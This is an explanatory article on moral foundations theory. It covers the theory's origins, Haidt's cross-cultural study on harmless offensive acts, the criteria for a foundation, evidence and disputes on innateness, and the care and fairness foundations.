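# Moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty

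## Where the theory came from and the terms it uses

Moral foundations theory belongs to moral psychology, the study of how people come to judge acts and persons right or wrong. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has developed it since 2004 with Craig Joseph, Jesse Graham and others. They hold that moral judgment grows out of several innate sensitivities, which they call foundations. Each foundation is a readiness, organized before any teaching, to notice and react to one kind of social situation. Cultures build norms and virtues on these foundations, and cultures and political groups develop them to different degrees.

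The usual list has six foundations. Care is a sensitivity to suffering, which leads people to dislike cruelty and approve of those who relieve pain. Fairness concerns cheating and repayment. People resent those who take without giving back, and feel guilty when they do it themselves. Loyalty concerns the group, whose members honour those who sacrifice for it and despise those who betray it. Authority concerns rank, both the deference that people owe to legitimate superiors and the protection that superiors owe in return. Sanctity, which older papers call purity, is the sense that some acts degrade the body or the soul even when they hurt nobody. Liberty, a later and more tentative addition, concerns resentment of people who dominate others. Researchers often call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they concern the welfare and rights of individuals. Loyalty, authority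 and sanctity are often called the binding foundations because, according to the theory, they hold groups together.

Moral foundations theory is descriptive, meaning that it makes claims about what people judge to be right. Normative claims are about what is right. A survey can check whether most adults in a town think it wrong to eat a dead pet, but it can't settle whether eating one is wrong. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, place their project firmly on the descriptive side. The word "foundation" is not meant as a justification here, though it can sound like one. An evolved source would not make a moral feeling correct or mistaken.

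### The taste comparison

People usually explain the theory by comparing morality to taste. Humans everywhere share five kinds of taste receptor (sweet, sour, salty, bitter and savoury), but cuisines differ enormously because each grew from local ingredients and history. Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, asked whether morality might work the same way, with a few "social receptors" common to all and many moral codes built to satisfy them. This is where the term moral "flavors" comes from. The comparison also implies that moral codes can vary only within limits, just as nobody could base a cuisine on grass and tree bark, an example of Haidt's quoted in Scientific American's *Jonathan Haidt and the Moral Matrix*.

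In *A New Science of Morality, Part 1*, Haidt (2010) joked about an invented restaurant, The True Taste, which serves only sweeteners because its owner has worked out that sweetness gives the most pleasure. A rival down the street serves only salt. The first restaurant stands for moral philosophers who reduce morality to welfare, and the second for those who reduce it to justice and rights.

The joke mixes a question about psychology (how many basic processes produce people's moral judgments) with one about value (how many basic things make acts right). On either question, moral monism is the view that morality has one basic element, such as welfare, justice or harm, and moral pluralism is the view that it has several, none reducible to the others. Utilitarianism, the sugar bar, is monism about value because it holds that the right act is the one that brings about the most welfare, counting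 everyone's equally. Deontologists hold that duties and rights require or forbid some acts even when violating them would do more good, and some deontologists list several separate duties. A utilitarian can accept all six foundations as psychology and still deny that five of them carry any moral weight of their own. Haidt more or less grants this. His complaint in the talk that both theories "taste bad to most people" is a claim about psychology.

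The comparison with taste is also limited because physiologists can find taste receptors in tissue, whereas psychologists have to infer the foundations from judgments, emotions and customs. This inference doesn't yield a firm number, and Graham and colleagues say there may be 74, or 122, or only five, but certainly more than one.

### The dispute over what counts as moral

When Haidt began graduate school in 1987, moral psychologists mostly studied how children reason, using a framework set by Lawrence Kohlberg. Building on Jean Piaget's work on children's thinking, Kohlberg gave children dilemmas, such as whether a man named Heinz should break into a pharmacy to steal a drug that would save his dying wife. He scored the children's reasons and gave little weight to whether they answered yes or no. As Haidt recounts in *The Righteous Mind* (2012), Kohlberg found six stages. Young children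 judge by what adults punish, older ones by rules and conformity, and some adolescents start to judge the rules themselves by whether they serve justice. Kohlberg wrote that virtue is one thing and that "the name of this ideal form is justice". He thought children advance through role-taking, which is practice at seeing a matter from someone else's position. In his scheme, loyalty and respect for authority belong to a middle stage that the best reasoners outgrow.

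Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that moral development had a second line, an ethic of care for the people one is connected to, which could not be derived from justice. Kohlberg eventually conceded this. Gilligan also thought that women relied on the ethic of care more than men did. Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When Morality Opposes Justice*, stress that both Kohlberg and Gilligan still saw morality as being about protecting individuals.

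Elliot Turiel, a former student of Kohlberg, found an easier test that doesn't reward children for being articulate. The researcher tells a child about a boy who comes to school without the required uniform, and asks whether that would be all right if the teacher allowed it, or at a school with no such rule. Children as young as five mostly say yes. When the story is about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing, nearly all say it would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it or the school had no rule against it. Turiel concluded that children separate morality, which covers harm, rights and justice and applies everywhere, from convention, which depends on local agreement.

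The anthropologist Richard Shweder doubted that the separation held outside the West. With two collaborators, he ran about 600 interviews in Chicago and in Bhubaneswar, a pilgrimage town in eastern India, using 39 short stories about broken rules. The Indian participants, including five-year-olds, treated most of the rules about food, dress and sex roles as universal and unalterable. In one story, a widow eats fish. Turiel and two colleagues replied that this story means something different in Bhubaneswar, where people believe that fish stimulates the sexual appetite and that a widow who eats it will act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. If so, the story has a victim, and Indians and Americans might agree that morality is about harm and disagree only about who gets hurt. Shweder's team could not answer this objection from their data because they had not asked people whether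 they saw any harm.

Shweder went on to distinguish three "ethics", ways of talking about right and wrong that cultures use in different proportions. In the ethic of autonomy a person is an individual with preferences, whom rights and justice protect. In the ethic of community a person holds a position in a family, caste or nation, and owes it duty, respect and loyalty. In the ethic of divinity a person is a soul housed in a body, and must not degrade it. On this view Kohlberg, Gilligan and Turiel had all been studying the first ethic. (Gilligan's care belongs there too, Haidt and Graham argue, because it concerns the welfare of particular individuals rather than the standing of a group.)

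Alan Fiske, another anthropologist and one of Haidt's teachers, proposed four relational models that people use both to conduct relationships and to judge them. In communal sharing, members pool what they have. In authority ranking, they defer or command by rank. In equality matching, they take turns and keep things even. In market pricing, they calculate using proportions and rates.

### Is it wrong to eat your dog?

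Haidt designed his doctoral research to add the control that Shweder's study lacked. For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias wrote stories about acts that offend but harm nobody. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A son breaks a deathbed promise to visit his mother's grave every week. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. In a story told only to adults, a man has intercourse with a supermarket chicken before cooking and eating it.

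They put these stories to 360 people in three cities: Recife, in the poor northeast of Brazil; Porto Alegre, in its wealthy and more European south; and Philadelphia. In each city they interviewed 30 adults and 30 children of high social class, and the same numbers of low social class. The high-class adults were university students. After each story the interviewer asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the participant, and whether someone should stop or punish the actor. Finally, the interviewer described two foreign countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were all right. Someone who wants the actor stopped or punished, and who thinks one of the countries has a bad custom, is treating the act as a moral matter.

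The adults' answers, in percent:

| Adults | Flag: stop or punish | Dog: stop or punish | All five stories: stop or punish | All five stories: wrong everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low class | 63 | 57 | 63 | 70 |
| Recife, high class | 23 | 40 | 35 | 26 |
| Porto Alegre, low class | 53 | 50 | 57 | 64 |
| Porto Alegre, high class | 17 | 33 | 34 | 29 |
| Philadelphia, low class | 50 | 80 | 63 | 63 |
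| Philadelphia, high class | 0 | 10 | 19 | 14 |

Averaged over the cities, lower-class adults wanted to stop or punish the actor in 61 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for students. Averaged over class, the cities differed by at most eight percentage points. Students in Philadelphia answered more like students in Brazil than like poorer adults living near their own campus.

Haidt, in *Cultural Psychology*, sums the study up as showing much more variation by class than between the two countries. That is right for the adults. The children's answers are less tidy. On the same question their class gap was 21 points and the gap between Brazil and the United States 19, and both look small beside the 41 points between Recife's children and Porto Alegre's. (The Philadelphia school board would not let the poorer children hear the kissing story, so they got a milder one about a boy who gorges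 on candy.)

Turiel's objection depended on the answers about harm. Adults named a victim other than the actor in only 13 percent of cases, and perceptions of harm did not differ significantly by class or city. The researchers then dropped every case in which a participant had named any victim or had not been bothered. The class gap remained. In Porto Alegre, low-class adults now called the acts wrong everywhere 79 percent of the time, and students 28 percent. So hidden victims do not explain the result if we accept what participants said about who was hurt, which later critics did not.

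Feelings predicted condemnation better than perceived harm did, but only in some groups. The three sets of students and the high-class Philadelphia children mostly let the acts pass. In these four groups, whether people saw harm in an act matched whether they called it universally wrong in 66 percent of cases, while whether the act bothered them matched in 55 percent. In the seven groups that mostly condemned the acts, the ​figures were 56 percent for harm and 70 percent for being bothered. Some of those who condemned the acts had trouble saying why. One child hesitantly suggested that the flag might clog the drain. Such episodes contributed to Haidt's later work on moral dumbfounding and the social intuitionist model, in which judgment usually begins with a moral intuition. In *The New Synthesis in Moral Psychology*, Haidt defines a moral intuition as a quick evaluative feeling about an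 act or a person, reached without awareness of any steps of reasoning.

The groups were small, and the researchers recruited them in different ways. In Philadelphia they paid passers-by three dollars, while in Brazil they recruited classmates, night-school pupils and household servants. All the high-class participants in Philadelphia were white and all the low-class ones were Black, so the effects of class and race can't be separated there, although the class gap also appears in Porto Alegre, where all the participants were white. Only 12 percent of adults' justifications and 5 percent of children's appealed to anything like divinity, Shweder's third ethic, and adults rarely appealed to it except in response to the chicken story. The study is good evidence that many people moralize acts they regard as harmless, but it has no bearing on whether the sensitivities behind those judgments are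 innate or how many there are.

### From four foundations to six

Haidt first tried to merge Shweder's ethics with Fiske's models, but they didn't fit together because Shweder classified moral talk and Fiske classified relationships. So he and Joseph, who studied ideas of virtue across cultures, surveyed five works: Shweder's and Fiske's, a theory of values, a catalogue of human universals, and the primatologist Frans de Waal's account of the building blocks of morality in other primates. They listed the situations that each author said people or chimpanzees react to as good or bad, and counted the "votes" for each. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five works. They drew purity instead from research on disgust and from the large body of religious law about food, sex and corpses.

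The 2004 paper proposes four modules, though later accounts, including one by Graham and colleagues, often credit it with five. It lists loyalty as one of the virtues under hierarchy and mentions an "ingroup" module only in an endnote, as the best candidate for a fifth. Haidt and Graham also write in their main text that the paper arrived at five systems, but they correct this in a footnote.

| 2004 | 2007 | From 2012 |
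|---|---|---|
| Suffering | Harm/care | Care/harm |
| Reciprocity | Fairness/reciprocity | Fairness/cheating |
| (endnote only) | Ingroup/loyalty | Loyalty/betrayal |
| Hierarchy | Authority/respect | Authority/subversion |
| Purity | Purity/sanctity | Sanctity/degradation |
| – | – | Liberty/oppression (proposed) |

Graham and colleagues date the new names to 2012, the year Haidt published *The Righteous Mind*, though he was already using nearly all of them in the 2010 talk. Each name now pairs a foundation with its violation. In the book, Haidt also proposed liberty as a sixth foundation.

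Five works are a modest basis for a claim about human nature, and they were hardly independent, since Fiske and Shweder had both advised Haidt. The list of foundations is best read as a shortlist that two well-read people drew up for others to test. Graham and colleagues treat it much that way, and predict that it will change in the coming years.

### Two statistics

Once they had a list of foundations, psychologists could write questionnaires to score each person on each one. They mostly report the results in two forms.

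A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two scores move together. It runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that is associated with variation in the other. A hypothetical correlation of 0.3 between loyalty scores and conservatism would therefore account for 9 percent of the variation in either. It would not show whether valuing loyalty makes people conservative, conservatism makes them value loyalty, or something else produces both.

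A standardised difference, written *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. A *d* of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, a person picked at random from the higher group will outscore a person picked at random from the lower one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the averages were equal.

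## What makes something a moral foundation

Haidt and Joseph chose their candidate foundations by looking for agreement among five works, but this method did not establish what qualifies as a foundation. Critics called the list arbitrary. Graham and colleagues responded in 2013 with four claims about the moral mind and five criteria that a candidate should meet.

Moral foundations theory makes four claims: nativism (part of the moral mind is innate), cultural learning (growing up in a particular culture reshapes that part), intuitionism (quick feelings produce most moral judgments, and reasoning mostly follows) and pluralism (our ancestors faced many recurring social problems, so there are many foundations). Graham and colleagues accept that the theory must be abandoned if psychologists disprove or generally give up any one of these claims. Nativism and pluralism are more open to challenge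 than the other two, since nobody doubts that children learn morality partly from their culture, and social psychologists are mostly comfortable with a large role for quick feelings.

### Innate as a first draft

Graham and colleagues use "innate" to mean "organized in advance of experience", a phrase they take from the psychologist Gary Marcus, and not necessarily fixed or present at birth. Marcus compares the mind to a book. The genes write a first draft, beginning in the womb and continuing through childhood, and experience revises it. An innate sensitivity may therefore appear late, and upbringing may change it greatly or nearly erase it. This kind of nativism is more plausible than the hardwired kind, but it is harder to test because a society with no visible trace of a foundation doesn't refute it.

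Graham and colleagues' main illustration is an experiment that Susan Mineka and Michael Cook published in 1988. Young rhesus monkeys that had shown no fear of snakes watched a video of an adult monkey reacting with fear to either a plastic snake or plastic flowers. Graham and colleagues report that a single viewing of the snake video taught the young monkeys to fear the snake, while a single viewing of the flower video did not teach them to fear the flowers. The monkeys were ready to learn one fear and not the other, which psychologists call preparedness.

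Graham and colleagues think moral learning probably works the same way. They suggest that children easily learn to want revenge just from seeing people get angry when treated unfairly, but that teaching children to love their enemies is much harder, even with a story about it every Sunday for 20 years. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment for it, and a moral version of the monkey study would be hard to run because it would require children who had never encountered unfairness. Even if children do learn revenge more easily than forgiveness, revenge may still be wrong.

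Graham and colleagues favour the view that this preparation comes from modules, small mental mechanisms that each specialize in one kind of problem, much as the body digests food with several specialized organs rather than one all-purpose organ. A foundation is a set of related modules working together. Unlike the philosopher Jerry Fodor, they do not use "module" to mean a sealed-off unit with a fixed place in the brain. They also borrow Dan Sperber's idea of a learning module, an inborn template that generates more specific modules as a child grows. Sperber, a cognitive anthropologist, drew on research into how birds learn their songs. Graham and colleagues add that readers who dislike modules can drop them, so long as they keep the idea of an inborn first draft of the moral mind.

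A mechanism that evolved to detect one thing will also respond to things that resemble it. Haidt calls what the mechanism evolved to detect its original trigger, and everything that sets it off today a current trigger. For care, the original triggers are signs of suffering or need in one's own child. The current triggers include baby seals, cartoon characters with childlike proportions, and distant strangers in newspaper stories. A vending machine that keeps someone's dollar can set off an anger that, on this account, evolved for dealing with cheats. The distinction explains how an old sensitivity could respond to a modern cause. It also gives theorists a lot of freedom in linking modern concerns to foundations, because almost any concern resembles some ancestral situation if described loosely enough.

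### How two girls come to differ over authority

Children in traditional Hindu households often have to bow to revered elders and guests, sometimes touching their heads to the floor or to the visitor's feet, and they also bow to the gods. Graham and colleagues describe a girl raised this way who, as an adult, automatically begins to bow when she first meets a respected politician. She has learned the feeling of respect and the movement itself, as well as the etiquette. In Sperber's terms, the original learning module has generated a new, more specific one, which links a way of seeing people to a way of acting towards them.

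A girl in a secular American household starts with the same learning modules but gets no such practice. She may reach adulthood with no special skill at noticing rank or showing deference, and she is more likely to hold anti-authoritarian values. Traces of the first draft may still survive. She might feel a vague respect for some older people and find it awkward to call them by their first names.

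The word "foundation" comes from an analogy. Suppose that aliens built the same five stone platforms at 100 sites around the world, and that people later built on them with local materials. One society might put a tall temple on a single platform and let the others decay, while another built a palace across all five. An observer would need photographs of a few dozen sites, not just one, to work out the number and shape of the platforms. Graham and colleagues argue that researchers likewise have to compare dozens of societies to find the moral foundations.

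Moral foundations theorists think that both an innate first draft and cultural learning are needed to explain morality. Without the first draft, a group could invent any utopian morality, such as "from each according to his ability, to each according to his need", and teach it to its children as easily as any other. All societies would share one moral code if there were no cultural learning.

The story of the two girls only illustrates nativism, and an opponent could explain it differently. Perhaps the Hindu girl learned to bow as she learned her family's recipes, by copying what she saw with an all-purpose ability to learn. To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to show that children learn deference more readily than some other habit their elders display just as often, as the monkeys learned to fear snakes but not flowers. Graham and colleagues had no such evidence for authority,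 and wrote that they knew of no research on how infants respond to signs of rank.

### Intuition first, reasoning afterwards

The third claim comes from the social intuitionist model, which Haidt published in 2001. In this model, a person who hears about an act has an immediate moral intuition, which usually settles the judgment. Deliberate reasoning tends to start later, when somebody asks for an explanation or might ask for one. By then the person has a judgment to defend, and reasons more like a lawyer than a scientist. The model is "social" because it treats moral reasoning as mainly preparation for dealing with other people. Haidt accepts that people deliberate and that reasoning can revise an intuition, but he thinks it seldom produces the initial judgment.

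Graham and colleagues call this model the prequel to moral foundations theory. If moral judgments come mostly from intuitions, psychologists need to know what kinds of intuitions there are, why people have them, and why they vary between cultures.

Some psychologists give reasoning a larger role. Joshua Greene describes quick emotional reactions competing with slower calculation, although he agrees that people often use reasoning to rationalize their quick reactions. Darcia Narvaez compares intuition and reasoning to dance partners, either of whom can lead. She also points out that expertise often begins with conscious deliberation and becomes automatic only with practice. Graham and colleagues concede that they paid too little attention to how moral judgment improves with experience. Narvaez's point also weakens the link between intuitionism and nativism. Someone who recoils instantly from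 a racist joke may be drawing on years of earlier thought, so a quick moral reaction is poor evidence of an innate foundation.

### Moral dumbfounding

The most famous support for the model comes from interviews in which people defended a moral judgment, ran out of reasons, and kept the judgment anyway. Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy named this moral dumbfounding in 2000. The standard story describes a brother and sister who have consensual sex using contraception. The interviewer argues against each reason people give for calling it wrong, and some end up saying that it just is. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just wrong?* that for almost two decades the evidence consisted of one study of 30 people that never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

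The main objection is that participants do not believe the stories. A researcher can stipulate that nobody came to harm, but a participant may still think that sex between siblings tends to end badly. Edward Royzman and colleagues offered people reasons for condemning the act, about harm and social norms, and people readily endorsed them. When the researchers excluded everyone who had done so, dumbfounding effectively disappeared.

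McHugh's group later set a stricter standard for excluding participants. They estimated that Royzman's criteria had a false exclusion rate of 50 percent, compared with less than 10 percent for their own. Under the new criteria, 17 to 19 percent of participants were still dumbfounded by the incest story.

This argument is hard to settle. Ticking a reason on a list is weak evidence that the reason produced the judgment, since intuitionists expect people to pick any respectable reason available. But if intuitionists can dismiss every stated reason as coming after the judgment, no reason a participant gives could count as evidence against their view.

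All of this research used Western participants until McHugh and colleagues tried the method on Chinese students, Indian adults, and a mixed group mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. Participants judged an act and read three counterarguments to common reasons for condemning it. They then chose one of three statements: that there was nothing wrong with the act, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Only the last answer counted as dumbfounded. Two stories were included as cases that people usually reason about: Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma and one about pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. The other two described incest and a laboratory assistant who eats meat from a corpse due for disposal. For the mixed group, the researchers replaced these two with milder stories from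 Haidt's 1993 study.

The dumbfounded answers, in percent:

| Sample | Heinz | Trolley | Incest | Corpse | Broken promise | Eating the dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, first group (42) | 19 | 21 | 17 | 31 | – | – |
| China, second group (123) | – | – | – | 38 | – | – |
| India (181) | 11 | 26 | 18 | 24 | – | – |
| Mixed, mainly Middle East and North Africa (253) | 12 | 19 | – | – | 9 | 16 |

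The figures for the mixed group are slightly low because they include people who skipped a story. Among the 215 who answered about the dog, 19 percent were dumbfounded. About half of the first Chinese group, about half of the Indian sample and 39 percent of the mixed group gave the dumbfounded answer at least once. For every story in every sample, more people said they had a reason than admitted to having none.

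So dumbfounding is not uniquely Western, though these participants were mostly students or graduates, and the Indian and mixed groups answered in English. The trolley results are harder to interpret, because in the Indian sample that story produced more dumbfounding than the incest story did, even though it has an obvious victim. Someone who condemns the push but "can't think of a reason" has surely noticed that a man dies. The answer may mean only that the person gave up after repeated counterarguments. If so, the same answer about incest can't show that people see no harm in it. Nor does it show that their judgment is mistaken, since a fluent speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule.

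### Five criteria, and how fairness meets them

Graham and colleagues defend pluralism partly on evolutionary grounds. Evolution produces piecemeal solutions to particular problems, so there is no reason to expect a simple design. Caring for children is a different problem from spotting cheats or avoiding disease, and a mind with a separate response to each would have had an advantage. This is a fair argument for expecting many mechanisms, but it doesn't establish their number or the boundaries between them. Kurt Gray and others reject pluralism and trace every moral judgment to perceived harm.

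Graham and colleagues propose five criteria for what counts as a moral foundation, using fairness as the example. They drew on a long debate about which emotions are basic, for which the psychologist Paul Ekman had drawn up criteria.

1. People commonly judge third parties by it, even when the act does not affect them. Hunter-gatherers, Iraqi merchants in Michigan and college roommates all gossip about those who cheat or take more than their share.
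2. Violations set off quick, automatic feelings. When an adult divides things unequally among children, the child who gets less often shows it on their face within a second.
3. The concern is widespread across cultures, though it need not be universal, because a culture may suppress a foundation. Nobody has yet identified a society in which reciprocity is not an important moral concern.
4. There is evidence of innate preparedness, either in other primates or in children too young to have learned the response. Infants notice when someone divides things unfairly between others.
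5. An evolutionary model explains how the trait helped individuals who had it, compared with members of the same group who lacked it. For fairness the model is Robert Trivers's theory of reciprocal altruism, in which it pays to cooperate with those who cooperate and to stop helping those who cheat.

A candidate that meets all five criteria must also be distinct from the existing foundations. Liberty and other proposed foundations still had to meet this requirement in 2013.

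Graham and colleagues say that fairness meets every criterion extremely well, but they are more cautious when they discuss the fourth, describing the primate evidence as largely anecdotal and the few laboratory results as disputed. Two other original foundations have weaker support, since they report no infant evidence for authority and no infant or primate evidence for sanctity. They wrote the criteria nine years after Haidt and Joseph's paper and ask that any new candidate meet them, so new candidates face a stricter test than the original foundations did.

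The third criterion is also fairly easy to meet. Hunter-gatherer societies are generally egalitarian, which seems to count against an authority foundation. Graham and colleagues reply, following the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, that these societies have to actively suppress would-be dominant males, and that hierarchies appear quickly once groups take up farming. Boehm may well be right, but if both hierarchy and its suppression support the foundation, cross-cultural evidence can hardly count against it. Graham and colleagues also admit that a universal practice need not be innate. For example, all societies have invented ways to carry water. The case for nativism therefore rests mostly on the fourth criterion.

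### What would count as evidence of innateness

Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland argued in 2011 that the theory's claim that moral foundations are innate lacked adequate support. They wrote that a claim that something is innate is "hand waving" unless it is supported by genetics, neurobiology and developmental psychology, or at least consistent with findings in those fields. They also found the theory's description of modules vague.

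Haidt and Joseph replied the same year with a more detailed account of moral modules. Graham and colleagues accept that developmental psychology is a crucial test and that earlier descriptions were underspecified. But they refuse to name genes or brain circuits, arguing that demanding them would "ban nativism from psychology". They point out that at the time nobody could find a set of genes that together explained even 5 percent of the variation in people's height, so nobody could be expected to find the genes for loyalty.

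They are right that a trait can be innate before anyone has found its genes, but Suhler and Churchland's milder request, that the claim should fit with the biology, is still reasonable. The height example is weaker now because geneticists have since explained far more of the variation. It also concerns why some people are taller than others, whereas nativism is about what people have in common.

The same confusion arises over heritability, which Graham and colleagues list among the findings that have favoured nativism. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that is associated with genetic differences between its members. Genes direct the growth of five fingers on nearly every human hand, and most people with fewer have lost some in accidents. The heritability of finger number is therefore close to zero, although few traits are more clearly innate. The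 philosopher Ned Block gave an example of a trait that is heritable but not innate. When only women in America wore earrings, wearing them was closely associated with a genetic difference, the one between the sexes.

Heritability is the share of variation in a trait that is due to genetic differences between people, so if everyone inherited the same predisposition to care about loyalty, its heritability would be zero. If twin studies show that loyalty scores are heritable, this helps explain why people differ, but it does not show that evolution prepared everyone to care about loyalty.

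### Helpers and hinderers

Infants offer a more direct test, since they have had less time to learn. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character struggling to climb a hill. A helper pushed it up, and a hinderer pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, the infants tended to reach for the helper. Graham and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence for the care foundation, and write that recent findings about infants "strongly support" nativism.

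Other laboratories had trouble repeating the finding that infants prefer helpers. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) used animated videos and had detailed advice from Hamlin. Of their 32 infants, 16 reached for the helper, the number expected by chance.

ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that pool their infant studies, later ran a much larger test. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and analyzed data from 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Of those who saw the hill scene, 49.34 percent preferred the helper. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed an object instead of a climber, and 55.85 percent of infants preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other. A *Correction*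 (2025) later reworded one secondary result but left the conclusions unchanged.

The consortium's members disagree mainly about how to interpret the numbers. The preference may be weaker than the early studies suggested, appear later, or not exist. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), who include Hamlin, add in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that the hill scene may be a poor way to elicit the preference, and that the pandemic may have affected the infants in some unknown way.

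Hamlin's own laboratory has since reported a more favourable result with a different scene. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) reports experiments in which infants watched online videos of a puppet that loses its ball. One character gives the ball back and another takes it away. The infants looked more at the character that always helped. Further experiments included characters that went against their usual behaviour once in five acts. The results were mixed when the odd act came last, and when it came first the infants showed no sign of preferring the more helpful character. Woo and colleagues also cite pooled analyses of the whole literature, which they say show a robust preference for helpers despite the failures.

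Journals favour positive results, which can bias pooled analyses, so a planned study of 567 infants deserves considerable weight against them. The 2026 experiments also measured looking, and infants may look longer at a character out of interest or confusion as well as liking. Even a reliable preference at eleven months could be learned, because by that age infants have spent most of a year with people who feed and comfort them. Care has other support, including the nurturing behaviour of primates and a well-developed theory of why animals help their kin. But the only infant study that Graham and colleagues list for care in their summary of the evidence is the 2007 hill experiment.

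## Care and fairness

Human children depend on adults for an unusually long time, even for mammals, and moral foundations theorists trace care to this dependence. Graham and colleagues argue that mothers who quickly noticed pain, hunger or fear in their children raised more of them to adulthood than less sensitive mothers. The care foundation is an innate readiness to notice such signs and respond with a wish to protect. Its characteristic emotions are compassion for the victim and anger at whoever caused the suffering. Cultures build virtues such as kindness on this foundation, but they don't all value them equally. Graham and colleagues cite Buddhists as people who value them highly, and classical Sparta and Nazi Germany as societies that valued them less.

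The mechanism for looking after one's own children can also make people cry over a stranger's, because strangers' babies and many young animals give off the same signs of need. This makes them current triggers of care. False alarms also do fairly little harm, since a mother who is briefly moved by a neighbour's baby loses a little time, but she may lose her own baby if she ignores it. Gossip and stories extend compassion further. Once people have a word like "cruel", they can apply it to the treatment of adults they have never met.

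This account explains concern for puppies better than concern for fish, which neither cry nor look like infants. Perhaps people who campaign for fish started from the thought that a puppy's pain matters and reasoned that a fish's pain does too. Moral foundations theory allows for such reasoning but gives it a small role in moral judgment.

### Care, empathy and counting

Care differs from empathy, which usually means sharing or understanding what another person feels. A father who calms his daughter when she is terrified of a harmless spider cares about her without sharing her fear. A con artist may understand a lonely widow's hopes and feel no compassion for her.

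Care also differs from impartial concern for welfare, which counts everyone's suffering equally. Suppose a charity can pay either for one girl's operation or for the treatment of eight other children who are just as ill. Its appeal shows the girl's photograph but mentions the others only as a number. Impartial concern favours treating the eight, but donors are likely to feel more compassion for the girl.

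Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov tested a similar case in 2005. Israeli participants gave more towards treating one identified child than other participants gave towards treating a group of eight. When people had to choose between the two appeals, they favoured the group. So people who respond strongly to a single victim can also take numbers into account, at least when they compare the options directly. The effect of a single victim may also be weaker than early studies suggested. In 2023 Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated a famous experiment in which a named girl had drawn larger donations than statistics about hunger, and found no such difference among about a thousand people.

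Utilitarians think that the money should go to the eight, however strongly people feel for the girl.

### Reciprocal altruism and cheats

The fairness foundation is supposed to have evolved to solve a different problem, how to gain from cooperating without being exploited. Robert Trivers's theory of reciprocal altruism starts from favours that cost the giver less than they are worth to the receiver. Call the cost *c*, the benefit *b*, and the probability of getting an equal favour back *w*. Doing the favour is worthwhile if *w* × *b* is greater than *c*. If sharing spare meat costs a hunter 1 unit and is worth 5 to a hungry neighbour, sharing is worthwhile when the chance of a return is better than one in five. Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023) note in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion* that such exchanges are most likely when the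 cost to the giver is low and the two people stay in contact and will probably swap roles.

A neighbour who takes the meat and never returns the favour gets 5 units for nothing. People who help everyone will therefore lose out to cheats. They do better to play "tit for tat", helping at first and then treating partners as those partners treated them. Emotions can make people do this without calculation. Gratitude prompts them to repay, anger to stop helping, and guilt to make amends. The original triggers are cheating and cooperation by one's own partners. Current triggers include marital infidelity and gossip about how strangers treat each other. The related virtues are justice and trustworthiness.

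Leda Cosmides argued in 1989 that people have a specialized ability to detect cheats. Her main evidence was a puzzle with four cards. In one well-known version, each card shows a customer's drink on one side and age on the other, and the visible sides read "beer", "cola", "25" and "16". People are asked which cards they must turn over to check that everyone drinking beer is over 18. Most correctly pick "beer" and "16", but most fail when the same logical puzzle is about letters and numbers. However, people also do well with rules about precautions, such as wearing gloves to clean up blood, where there is no cheat to catch. They may have a more general ability to check rules about what people must or may do.

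### Dividing $600

"Fair" can mean several things when people divide money. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe together earn $600 by clearing a garden. Ana works for six hours, Ben for three and Chloe for one. Ana has no debts, Ben owes $150 in rent and Chloe owes $450 for medicine.

| | Hours worked | Debt | Equality | Proportionality | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | $0 | $200 | $360 | $0 |
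| Ben | 3 | $150 | $200 | $180 | $150 |
| Chloe | 1 | $450 | $200 | $60 | $450 |

Under equality, everyone gets the same amount. Under proportionality, which many psychologists call equity, each person's share matches their contribution. Under need, the money goes to those who lack most. *Neoliberalism and the Ideological Construction of Equity Beliefs* (Goudarzi, Badaan and Knowles, 2022) notes that some theorists treat equality and need as one principle, because both can aim at leaving people equally well off. Here, dividing the money by need leaves all three people with nothing after they pay their debts, although Ana worked six hours.

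Proportionality also depends on what counts as a contribution. If Ben is strong and cleared half the garden in his three hours, he gets $180 if pay is based on time but $300 if it is based on output.

Luck complicates judgments about fairness. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for three views about how two people should divide their joint earnings, *X*. Each person produces an amount *a*, which sells at a price *p* that they can't control.

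- The egalitarian share is *X*/2.
- The meritocratic share is *X* × *a*₁/(*a*₁ + *a*₂), which ignores the prices.
- The libertarian share is *X* × *a*₁*p*₁/(*a*₁*p*₁ + *a*₂*p*₂), which is simply what the person's own goods earned.

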